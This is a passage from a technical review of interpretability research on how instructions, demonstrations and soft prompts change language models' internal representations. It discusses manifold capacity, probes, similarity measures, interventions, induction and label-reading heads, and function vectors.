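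Capacity also depends on the amount of data. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) put capacity for M points per manifold and random labels between 2/M, for points with no class structure, and 2, for classes that have shrunk to single points. The lower limit is 0.1 with 20 points and 0.02 with 100, so they compared their image classes with a baseline made by shuffling images between classes. They also found that capacity levelled off only at around 50 classes, far more than the five emotions. A capacity of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but it is reasonable to compare the capacities of two prompts on the same sentences.

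### Average directions and the best direction

Because the projections are random, capacity measures how well the classes separate along typical directions, which can differ greatly from how well they separate along the best one. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, illustrate this with two classes in a plane, centred at (μ, 0) and (−μ, 0). Both have a horizontal spread of σ₁ and a vertical spread of σ₂. On a line at angle θ to the horizontal, the best possible accuracy is

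Φ( μ |cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 2 and σ₁ = 1 this gives:

| Vertical spread σ₂ | Accuracy on the horizontal line | Accuracy on a line at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 59.1% |

The best classifier does equally well in all three cases, but capacity falls as the vertical spread grows. A prefix could therefore raise capacity just by reducing variation unrelated to emotion, such as differences in topic. The upper limit on accuracy in Yang and colleagues' theorem would stay the same, because it depends on the best direction.

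Chou and colleagues defend the average by arguing that a decoder learns from limited data and may not find the best direction. When the critical dimension is low, even a poorly chosen direction works. This argument applies only loosely to a frozen language model, because its later layers use fixed directions that are neither random nor the best for the task.

### Dimension, radius and correlations

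Capacity can rise because each cloud changes shape or because the clouds move relative to one another. Kirsanov and colleagues describe the shape with two numbers. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a cloud fills. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along its principal axes (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix), then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but one of them has two thirds of the total variance. Three equal variances would give 3.

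Small samples make estimates of the participation ratio (PR) too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that when all coordinates are known and only the number of inputs is limited, 1/(estimated PR) is roughly 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(true PR). With 100 sentences, a true PR of 50 gives an estimate of about 33 and a true PR of 25 gives 20, so a prompt that halved the PR from 50 to 25 would seem to reduce it by only 40%.

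Kirsanov and colleagues define a cloud's radius as the largest distance between any two of its points. This is simple, but one unusual sentence can determine the radius, and doubling every state doubles it without affecting capacity. Cohen and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by measuring spread relative to the distance between the clouds' centres. They also use only anchor points, which fix the position of a separating boundary.

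The remaining influence on capacity is how the clouds are arranged. If the centres of Joy and Surprise lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, few boundaries put them on opposite sides. Capacity rose when Cohen and colleagues moved the centres to random positions while keeping each cloud's shape. The directions in which the clouds spread also matter, because when two clouds vary along the same axis, a boundary parallel to that axis avoids the variation in both. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) extends the theory to correlated centres and axes. Kirsanov and colleagues measure how closely each cloud's axes align with those of other clouds and with its own centre.

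### Sentence-level and last-token states

Kirsanov and colleagues compute these measures twice at every layer, once at the last position and once on the average of the sentence's content tokens, because information about the emotion can be present in the sentence before it reaches the last position. Each content token draws only on what precedes it, so no single one summarises the sentence, and the signs of fear may be spread over several. Averaging should cancel features of individual words and preserve what the tokens share, though this is a hypothesis. The average also covers the same tokens under every prompt.

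Averaging over tokens can hide local changes. In a 15-token sentence, a change at "blood" shifts the average by one fifteenth of its size, and opposite changes at two tokens can cancel. An attention head at the last position can still attend to "blood" alone. A soft prompt that leaves sentence-level capacity unchanged may therefore still have altered the representation of the one token that matters. Measuring capacity at individual token positions would test for this.

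### Changes that capacity misses

Capacity stays the same if all the states are rotated, because the random matrix S favours no direction, or if they are all multiplied by the same positive number. This is useful at the final layer. The quarter turn in the earlier toy model raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, and a measure of representation quality should not include that gain. It is a weakness in the middle of the network, because the frozen matrices of layer 13 respond to particular directions, so rotating the sentence's states in layer 12 would change what the model computes from them. Equal capacity with and without a soft prompt therefore doesn't show that the two representations are equal.

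Capacity can also change without the classes becoming easier to tell apart, because the boundary has to pass through the origin. In one dimension, suppose Joy sits at 1 and Fear at 3. Both are positive, so the origin doesn't separate them. Subtracting 2 from both puts them at −1 and 1, on opposite sides of the origin. A prefix can easily add a constant shift like this. Subtracting the average state before measuring capacity would remove the effect.

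Finally, a model may not use the information that makes its states separable. Changing the states can also steer the output even when the answer can't be decoded from them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of demonstrations by Nadaf that covered 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a function vector steered the output even though three decoding methods failed to recover the answer from the states.

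### Linear probes and the model's own readout

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on recorded states while the language model stays frozen. Comparing the probe with the readout is particularly fair at the final layer because both are linear maps of the same vector, as *RepProbe* (2026) explains for video models that miscount repeated actions. If the probe finds the right count and the model gives a wrong one, the failure must be in the output step.

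Kirsanov and colleagues infer from capacity and accuracy that soft prompts mainly improve readout alignment. For future work, they suggest comparing trained classifiers (probes) with the unembedding matrix. This comparison could test their conclusion more directly if it separates several kinds of error.

Scoring the whole vocabulary can introduce a measurement error. Suppose a Fear sentence gives "Fear" a score of 5, "Joy" 3 and "The" 6. A constant vector that adds 2 to every label's score makes "Fear" the top answer without changing how the emotions compare. Comparing only the five emotion labels removes this error.

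Another depends on where in the state the information lies. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) points out that four answer options have only three independent score differences. Information outside the directions that determine those differences can't directly affect which option scores highest. With five emotions, only four of the state's 4,096 directions determine the differences. A probe on the full state tests whether the information is present, and restricting the probe to those directions tests whether it is where the readout can use it.

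In this invented example, each prompt does everything the one above it does and adds a further improvement:

| | Model, whole vocabulary | Model, five labels | Probe, four readout directions | Probe, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 10% | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Favours the label words | 40% | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Turns the states towards the readout | 78% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Separates the classes better | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

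Kirsanov and colleagues' account predicts something close to the third row. A clear rise in the last column would count against it.

Probes have an advantage when they get more labels than the model does. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B's states were more accurate than the model's own answers at identifying which capabilities a query requires, but the model had only four examples in its context. Extra labels don't always explain the gap. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) compared models with simple learners that updated on the same final-layer states one example at a time, and some linear learners were more accurate than the models. For a soft prompt, a fair comparison trains the probe on the same 500 sentences as the prompt and tests it on new ones. The controls used by He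 and colleagues are also useful, including a probe that uses only the prompt's tokens and one trained on random numbers.

If the probe already scores 99% without a prompt, its accuracy has almost no room to improve, but capacity can still rise, as the two-class example shows.

### Similarity between states

Similarity measures compare the states with and without a prompt and usually ignore the labels. For centred kernel alignment, which Wang, Chen and colleagues applied to prefix-tuning, subtract the average state in each condition. Then let K hold the dot products between all pairs of sentences without the prompt, and L the dot products with it:

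CKA = tr(KL) / √( tr(KK) · tr(LL) )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value near 1 for the sentence-level states would be good evidence that a soft prompt had left the arrangement of the sentences mostly unchanged. A low value would show that the arrangement had changed, but the change might involve topic or sentence length rather than emotion.

A probe trained on states without the prompt and then applied to states with the prompt would detect a rotation, which both capacity and CKA miss. If this probe fails but a new one trained on the states with the prompt succeeds, the information is still there but in different directions.

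A method from *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett, 2026) could test the readout account. Gorbett fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the final states of one language model to those of another, then passed the mapped states to the second model's frozen output layer. This largely preserved classification performance and sometimes produced usable text. For a soft prompt, one would fit a single map from the unprompted to the prompted final states. If the mapped states of new sentences gave nearly the same answers as the prompt, then applying the same affine change to every final state would be enough to explain the prompt's effect on accuracy, though not how the model produces that change. Limiting the map to a rotation and a shift would make the test stricter, since a general matrix can also shrink irrelevant variation.

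### Interventions

To find out whether the model uses a change in its states, researchers have to alter the states and observe the answers. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that even this can easily mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off five attention heads damaged arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. The repair suggests that this head determines which operation the model performs. Quirke then moved the heads' outputs from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem and found that they carried over general context, not the instruction to add. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both problems asked for the same operation.

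For a soft prompt, the corresponding experiment copies the content tokens' states from a run with the prompt into a run without it. If accuracy rises, the changed encoding of the sentence helps the model answer. States from a soft prompt trained to classify topics would serve as a control. If they raise accuracy just as much, the benefit isn't specific to emotion. The reverse experiment keeps the prompt in place but replaces the content tokens' states at every layer with those from a run without it. If accuracy doesn't fall, the direct route from the prompt to the last position is sufficient.

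Even if a route is sufficient to produce a behaviour, the model may not normally rely on it. Quirke cites earlier work in which an intervention succeeded through a pathway that played no part in the original behaviour. Measuring separability and alignment again after disabling each route, as Yang and colleagues did with attention heads, would show which of the two that route had supported.

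## The three kinds of prompt compared layer by layer

Kirsanov and colleagues found that instructions, demonstrations and soft prompts had very different effects in the network's middle layers, even though all three worked reasonably well. Some of their measurements fit badly with their conclusion that soft prompts mainly improve readout alignment.

### A dataset with three sets of labels

To see how a prompt for one task affects information that only another task needs, they wanted sentences with several unrelated labels. They found no suitable dataset, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one. Every sentence has a sentiment (one of the five emotions), a topic (Entertainment, Politics, Health, Sports or Technology) and an intent (Literal, Idiomatic, Metaphorical, Sarcastic or Humorous). The sentence about blood test results is labeled Fear, Health and Literal. A mock compliment to a team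 that keeps fumbling the ball is labeled Anger, Sports and Sarcastic.

Claude wrote ten sentences per request. For example, one request fixed the topic as technology and the intent as humorous, and asked for two sentences per emotion that did not state the emotion directly. Other requests fixed the emotion and varied the topic or the intent. Kirsanov and colleagues kept 1,000 sentences, half for demonstrations and training and half for testing. Each half has 100 sentences per category in each of the three label sets.

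The models were Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 entries. Both were base models, without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the results for instructions may not apply to the chat models most people use. The baseline was a "raw" prompt containing only the sentence, placed between "Text:" and "Category:".

For demonstrations, they drew between 1 and 40 examples at random, covering the labels as evenly as possible, and averaged the results over three draws. They trained the soft prompts with the Adam optimiser in batches of 16 sentences. The learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fell by 10% after each of the 30 passes through the data. Training took roughly 950 updates. They saved the prompt at 50 points, most of them early, to track capacity as the prompt improved.

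Because text written by one language model may be unusually easy for another, they also compared instructions and demonstrations on two public datasets. AG News contains news items labelled with one of four topics, and TREC contains questions labelled by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, place or number. These tests used about 65 texts per category.

On the emotion task, the instruction was more accurate than prompts with up to five demonstrations. With more demonstrations, accuracy rose above the instruction's and soon levelled off. Soft prompts did better than demonstrations on all three tasks, with no clear difference between 1 vector and 20. However, each soft prompt was trained on 500 labelled sentences, while a demonstration prompt contained at most 40.

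### The states of the sentence itself

In Llama's sentence-level states, demonstrations raised the capacity for emotion in the early and middle layers, peaking around layer 12 of 32, and more examples raised it further. The clouds of points for the five emotions filled fewer dimensions, and their arrangement relative to one another improved. The instruction had a much weaker effect. With a soft prompt, the peak near layer 12 did not appear at any stage of training, and the changes that did occur were in later layers.

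The labels in the demonstrations had surprisingly little effect on the peak. Kirsanov and colleagues replaced the emotion words with letters in one version and shuffled them consistently in another, so that every Joy sentence, for instance, was labeled "Anger". Sentence-level capacity was almost the same with these labels as with the original ones. Even demonstrations of a different task, with topics or intents as labels, raised the capacity for emotion in the same layers, though by less than demonstrations with emotion labels.

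So most of the effect seems to come from the example sentences, and relevant labels add to it. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that seeing sentences of a certain kind makes the model represent further sentences of that kind better, whatever the task. A simpler possible explanation is that any long text would have this effect. In the raw prompt, the sentence comes almost at the start of the context, while forty demonstrations put hundreds of tokens in front of it. A control with equally long but unrelated text, such as forty lines of a cookbook, would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

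Other evidence suggests that instructions do little to improve the average state of a text. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, trained classifiers on the averaged token states of three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They prefixed each text with instructions for the task, instructions for other tasks, or lists of random words. Relevant instructions gave no consistent advantage, and random words sometimes helped too. With GPT-2, the only one of the three that uses causal masking, every kind of prefix made the classifiers worse on toxic comments and film reviews. However, these models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers looked only at the last layer or two, so they would have missed an effect in the middle layers.

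A prefix can change how a model represents a sentence even when the capacity curve is flat, because rotating the representations doesn't change their capacity. An experiment with hidden maps shows that this can matter in practice. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned fruits to the points of a grid and gave models a list of fruits visited on a random walk. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration was a complete problem of this kind, with the fruits in new places.

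Accuracy rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 0 to 32. A linear probe on the fruit tokens of the final problem decoded which fruits were neighbours equally well at every number of demonstrations. But probes trained on states with demonstrations failed on states without them, because the information had moved to different directions. Matsutani and colleagues also removed the directions that carried the map of neighbours. Relative to removing random directions, this did more damage with demonstrations than without them, so the model relied more on the map when demonstrations were present.

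The demonstrations had therefore changed the representation of the content tokens in a way that helped the model, while the map was still as easy to decode. A soft prompt could do the same to the emotion sentences without producing a peak at layer 12.

### The state at the last position

At the final colon, all three kinds of prompt made the emotions easier to separate. The instruction's effect began as early as layer 8 and lasted to the end of the network. Similarly, Cheng and Kriegeskorte found across six models that deeper layers grouped the last-token states more closely by the attribute the instruction was about.

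Demonstrations raised last-token capacity above the level reached with the instruction, and even a couple of examples were enough. With a soft prompt, the rise started later in the network than with either of the others. It grew during training, and in the late layers capacity ended up between those for the instruction and the demonstrations. The order of the three in accuracy is different:

| Prompt | Sentence-level capacity, early and middle layers | Last-token capacity, late layers | Accuracy on the emotion task |
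|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Little change | Lowest of the three | Better than up to five demonstrations, worse than larger sets |
| Demonstrations | Clear rise with a peak near layer 12 | Highest | Rises with the number of examples, then levels off |
| Soft prompt (five vectors) | No peak | In between | Highest |

The soft prompt gets more answers right than the demonstrations, even though its last-token states are less separable by this measure. The same is true of the instruction compared with two or three demonstrations. Separability can't explain either difference, so Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the states produced by the soft prompt and the instruction must be better aligned with the readout.

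That inference is reasonable, but the pattern could also arise because some prompts convey better than others which words count as answers. With fewer than five demonstrations, at least one of the five emotion words never appears in the context, whereas the instruction lists them all. Kirsanov and colleagues compared scores across the entire vocabulary, so a model that hasn't seen the word "Surprise" may answer with a different word even if it has recognised the emotion. A soft prompt has learned the five answer words from 500 examples, so some of its advantage could come from raising those words' scores whatever the input.

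### Five examples, good and bad

The clearest evidence that accuracy and capacity don't always change together comes from prompts with exactly five demonstrations. Kirsanov and colleagues drew many such sets, and accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the sentences and their order. Label imbalance can't explain this range, because they kept the labels as even as possible and each set therefore had one example of every emotion.

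Final-layer capacity barely varied between these runs. In the five worst runs, capacity followed nearly the same course through the layers as in the five best, and was still well above the capacity with an instruction. The emotions were therefore about as separable in the failed runs as in the successful ones. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to the readout.

The failures, with accuracy below 0.1, are worse than guessing, since a model that answered "Joy" every time would be right on a fifth of the test sentences. To do much worse, a model must either confuse the emotions systematically or give answers that aren't emotion labels. The second seems more likely with a prompt that never states the task. For example, "Health" would be a sensible answer after "Category:" if the text is about a blood test.

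If that is what happened, the worst sets of examples failed to show the model what kind of answer to give, and the directions that separate the emotions may have been fine. Kirsanov and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers, but scoring the same runs on the five labels alone would show whether this happened.

### Letters and shuffled labels

The letter-coded and shuffled labels had little effect on the sentence-level states but did affect the last-token states. With letters, the model needed more examples to learn which letter stood for which emotion, and last-token capacity was much lower than with the emotion words. The sentence-level states contained information about the emotion, but it reached the last token in a less separable form, so the loss of accuracy isn't purely a readout problem.

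With shuffled labels, the result was almost the opposite. Last-token capacity was similar to that with the true labels, but accuracy was low whether Kirsanov and colleagues scored answers against the shuffled labels or the original ones. They infer that the representation was intact but the readout was misaligned.

Capacity can't show as much here, because it measures only how well the groups of sentences separate. If every Joy sentence is now called "Anger" and every Anger sentence "Fear", the sentences still fall into the same five groups. Capacity would be equally high in a model that had worked out the new names but couldn't express them and in one that recognised the emotions but never learned the new names. "Readout misalignment" describes both cases correctly, since the Joy states don't point towards "Anger" in either, but the two models would need different remedies.

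Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested switched labels on eight models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. The prompts also contained an instruction that named the labels. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight demonstrations, leaving out answers that matched no label:

| Dataset | Accuracy with true labels in the examples | With switched labels: answers that match the true label | With switched labels: answers that match the switched label |
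|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 labels) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| AG News (4 labels) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On the film reviews, the model followed the examples about half the time and the ordinary meaning of the words the other half. On AG News, 35.3% of the answers matched neither. That resembles the emotion task, where accuracy was low by both standards. The examples were strong enough to disturb the model's usual answers and too weak to replace them. (Krishna Kumar puts more weight on a "semantic override rate" that was exactly zero in every test. It counts answers that match both the true label and the switched one. As those always differ, the rate could not have been anything but zero.)

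### What happens to information the task doesn't need

Kirsanov and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt (for sentiment, topic and intent) against three sets of labels. They measured capacity in each of the nine combinations as a multiple of its value for the raw sentence. At the sentence level, demonstrations of any of the three tasks raised capacity for all three label sets, as with the emotions.

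At the last position, adding more demonstrations of an unrelated task, topic classification, made the emotions easier to separate in the earlier layers but harder to separate in the later ones. Demonstrations of the matching task raised capacity from about layer 12 to the end. The reversal with unrelated demonstrations makes sense if the final state has to produce a single word. The model can represent both emotion and topic while it is still processing what the sentence is about, but variation in emotion interferes when the answer has to be "Health".

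A soft prompt trained on one task greatly reduced the last-token capacity for the other two tasks, more than demonstrations did. Some of this loss also appeared in the sentence-level states of the later layers, so soft prompts change how the model represents the content tokens as well as the last position.

The loss of emotional information at "blood" may not matter much for the answer, though. The word's state in layer 30 can influence the answer only through attention in the two remaining layers, and its state after the final layer can't influence the answer at all. The loss could be a side effect of how the prompt changes predictions. The model predicts the next token at every position, so a prompt that makes topic words more likely at the colon may also make them more likely after "blood". In the very different task of solving mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues found that a soft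 prompt kept 80% of its benefit when only the response tokens could attend to it, but 33% when only the question tokens could.

### More than a better match with the readout

The soft prompts raised capacity for the task they were trained on and lowered it for the others. Improved readout alignment alone cannot explain this, because it would only rotate the last-token states towards the right unembedding vectors, leaving capacity unchanged for emotions, topics and intents. The soft prompts therefore changed the late last-token states, but not only by rotation.

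One possible explanation is a constant shift, in which the prompt adds the same vector to every state. Capacity depends on where the clouds lie relative to the origin. So does the correlation between a cloud's axes and its centre, which is one of the measures Kirsanov and colleagues use to explain capacity. For example, suppose a cloud is centred at (3, 0) and varies only vertically. Its axis is perpendicular to the direction of its centre, so the correlation is 0. If a prompt adds (0, 4) to every state, the centre moves to (3, 4) and the correlation rises to 4/5 = 0.8, even though all the clouds keep their shapes and their positions relative to each other.

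In their experiments with demonstrations, this correlation, like capacity, behaved differently for matching and unrelated tasks. For soft prompts, they attribute the difference mainly to how the clouds are aligned relative to one another. Shifts of this kind are common. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte exchanged one instruction for another, a constant shift accounted for the largest part of the change they could explain. If subtracting the average state greatly reduced the differences in capacity, the soft prompts would have caused less reorganisation than the curves suggest.

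The other possible explanation is that the soft prompt shrinks variation unrelated to the task, which would fit the losses for unrelated labels. This would change the representation itself, but it wouldn't necessarily add information about emotion or make the best possible classifier more accurate.

Yang and colleagues ran the test that could tell these apart, but only for demonstrations. At each layer, they trained a logistic classifier on some of the last-token states and tested it on the rest. They compared this score with several measures of how well the states align with the label words. Their main model was Llama 2 70B, and they used six classification datasets.

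Eight demonstrations improved the model's accuracy by about 80 percentage points over a prompt without examples, yet the trained classifier did almost as well without them. Separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, and alignment with the label words rose sharply afterwards. Between 4 and 24 demonstrations, separability hardly changed while alignment kept improving. (A gain of 80 points leaves at most 20% for the prompt without examples. Most of these datasets have two or three labels, so a model that merely guessed among the labels would have done better. Here too, many of the errors were probably answers that weren't labels.)

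This seems to contradict Kirsanov and colleagues, who found that demonstrations improve the representation at the last position as well as the alignment. The two groups also disagree about meaningless labels. Kirsanov and colleagues saw last-token capacity drop when the labels were letters, while Yang and colleagues, who used symbols such as @ and #, attribute the loss of accuracy to weaker alignment.

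At least part of the disagreement comes from the measures. A trained classifier that already does well when the prompt has no examples has little room to improve, while capacity can keep rising as irrelevant variation disappears. The alignment measures can rise for the same reason. One of them is the share of the total variance that lies along the difference between two label words. Suppose the variance is 1 along this direction and 9 in all others combined, so the share is 10%. If a prompt reduces the 9 to 1 and changes nothing along this direction, the share rises to 50%, but the two labels' scores differ by as much as before for every sentence, so the choice between them stays the same.

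Alignment has improved fivefold by this measure, and capacity would probably rise too. One group could report better alignment and the other a better representation, even though both were describing the same shrinkage. The rise in late-layer capacity under soft prompts could be described either way until someone trains classifiers on those layers' hidden states.

Kirsanov and colleagues leave the comparison of trained classifiers with the readout to future work. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* had already made this comparison for demonstrations at the final layer. With OPT-2.7B, class averages estimated from a single labelled prompt per class beat the label words. The same method worked less well on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary than on the final states, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better label words. More demonstrations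 also helped this classifier, whereas demonstrations barely helped Yang and colleagues' trained classifier. The difference may arise because class averages are crude and irrelevant variation can easily upset them.

For soft prompts, the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the readout's should close during training, because the training loss rewards closing it. The classifier's own accuracy is more informative, and the 50 saved prompts would be ideal for tracking it. If it stayed level while the model's accuracy rose, that would be good evidence for the readout account.

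### How far the soft-prompt results reach

The evidence for instructions and demonstrations is broader than that for soft prompts. Kirsanov and colleagues plot results for instructions and demonstrations on both models and on the two public datasets. All their published capacity curves for soft prompts use a five-vector prompt and come from Llama 3.1 8B on the sentences that Claude wrote.

Five vectors are also a very short prefix compared with forty demonstrations, but length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, at least in accuracy. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) found that soft prompts with as many vectors as the demonstrations had tokens were not consistently more accurate than prompts of 32 vectors, though it didn't measure capacity in that comparison.

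The starting point of training mattered more there. Soft prompts that started as the embeddings of actual demonstrations did much better than ordinary ones, even with the same number of trainable parameters. A soft prompt that starts as the embeddings of forty demonstrations gives the model the same input as the demonstrations themselves, so before the first update it would produce the whole peak at layer 12. The soft prompts that lacked this peak in Kirsanov and colleagues' experiment started as copies of the word "Category", so the result shows only where gradient descent leads from there in about 950 steps. It doesn't show that soft prompts can't reorganise the middle layers, or that training would remove the peak if it were there at the start.

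Finally, the emotion task has a one-word answer, so the model has to combine all the relevant information at one colon. A model that reasons in several steps writes intermediate results and uses them later. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures capacity throughout this kind of reasoning, including on a task in which a model checks whether someone meets a list of criteria. The capacity for each criterion rose while the model was evaluating it, fell afterward, and rose again when the model used the result in a later step. Comparing prompts on such a task would require measuring capacity at many positions in the response, because at any single position the capacity for most of the relevant information may be between two peaks.

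## How demonstrations act inside the model

The simplest way to use an example is to copy from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction together:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from every token to the one before it. At C, it adds the information that B came just before.
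2. An induction head in a later layer compares the second B with earlier positions. It finds the position that came after a B, which is C, and copies C's identity into the state at the second B.

This kind of copying isn't enough for the emotion task. Every label in the context follows "Category:", so an induction head at the final colon attends to all of them. From this the model can learn that answers look like "Joy" and "Anger", but not which answer suits a sentence about a blood test. To find that, the head would have to favour labels whose sentences resemble the new one. Cho, Kato and colleagues proposed three steps for this in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024). The model encodes each text, merges the encoding of each example with its label, and retrieves the labels whose texts resemble the query.

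### How a label becomes linked to its example

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces these steps head by head in three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts contained up to twelve labelled sentences. Many of the labels were invented, such as "foo" for a sentence about a pleasant evening and "bar" for one about a bad meal, so the models can't have learned their meanings in pretraining.

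The hidden state at a label token holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from the label token to that sentence and write its class into the label token's state. In later layers, about ninety "reader" heads attend from the last position to the labels whose class matches the query's, and copy those labels. The class affects the label token's key, xⱼK, which determines how much attention the token gets. The label's identity is in the value, xⱼVO, which the head copies.

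Gao and Gao separated the two by changing a prompt, then copying only the keys or only the values at the label tokens from the changed run into the original one. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label:

| Change to the examples (Qwen3-4B) | Change in margin | What carried it in layers 21–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" everywhere | −7.18 | Values, 86% |
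| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | Keys, −2.35 |
| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 | Almost nothing |

At the last position, two attention heads compute the class of the query sentence. Copying only their outputs from a prompt whose query belonged to the other class had 40% of the effect of changing the query itself.

The readers work only if something in the prompt activates them. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Heads in the first ten layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. Their signal reaches the last position and lowers the readers' attention to the prompt's first token, an attention sink, which receives attention that heads don't use elsewhere.

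Suppose an attention head gives six matching labels a weight of 3 each, six other labels a weight of 1 each, the attention sink 10, and all other tokens a combined 2. The matching labels get 18/36, or half, of the attention. If the sink's weight were six times larger, they would get 18/86, or 21%. When Gao and Gao added the signal to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's weight relative to the matching labels fell by a factor of 6 to 38 in the three heads they list.

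This may help explain the failures that Kirsanov and colleagues saw with five demonstrations, where no label repeated. It can't fully explain them, because their most successful sets of five had no repeats either. The signal also seems to matter less in Llama models. With four demonstrations and no repeated label, Llama-3.2-3B answered with one of the labels 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

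Adding examples does little to increase the share of attention that a label-reading head gives to the correct label. One such head gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Another two dozen heads push the model away from the label that appeared most recently. Removing them nearly tripled the average margin, but the model then tended to favour whichever label came last.

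The circuit shows how a model can use demonstrations through the direct route from prefix to last position. It does not require the demonstrations to change the states at the query's content tokens. However, it covers a narrow task, mostly a choice between two labels, and only about 60% of the effect of changing the query's class passes through the readers.

### Function vectors

In some tasks, no example contains the answer. If the context pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, a model asked about Kenya can't copy "Nairobi" from anywhere. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. Their method compares prompts like these:

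```
Correct:   France: Paris   Japan: Tokyo   Peru: Lima    Kenya:
Shuffled:  France: Lima    Japan: Paris   Peru: Tokyo   Kenya:
```

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for the task and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average āₕ for head h.
2. Run the model on shuffled prompts, replacing the output of one head at a time with its average. The head's causal indirect effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer: CIE(h) = p(Nairobi | shuffled prompt, output of h set to āₕ) − p(Nairobi | shuffled prompt).
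3. Average the effects over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum v = Σ āₕ is the function vector for that task.

For example, if replacing a head's output raises the probability of "Nairobi" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. The shuffled prompt still lists capital cities, so a head that only encodes that the answer should be a city has little effect in this test.

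To use the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the last-token state about a third of the way through the network. Given the words "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the country-capital vector, it continued with Amsterdam. These are the average accuracies on six tasks:

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
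|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores.

The same vector works for every country, so it can't contain the answers. Later layers have to supply "Amsterdam" from the model's weights, and adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a similar division between heads. The outputs of some heads decode to words for the task, such as "capital city", and the outputs of others decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". The paper hypothesizes that the outputs of the first kind guide what the second kind retrieves.

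A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues decoded the country-capital vector with the readout, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They built a new vector that matched the original only in its top 100 decoded words. On prompts without examples, accuracy fell from 83% with the original vector to 58% with the new one. For antonyms, it fell from 48% to 5%.

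Some function vectors can also be combined. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item", added the one for "capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J reached 60% accuracy with the combined vector, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations of the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson found a related effect at the same time. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), they took an intermediate state from a run with demonstrations and inserted it into a run without them. Pythia 12B then named country capitals with 58% accuracy, compared with 82% when it was given the demonstrations. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on regression problems. They found that task vectors form, but often weakly, and that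 deeper models seem to spread the information over several layers. A single vector may therefore capture only part of what a model gets from its demonstrations.

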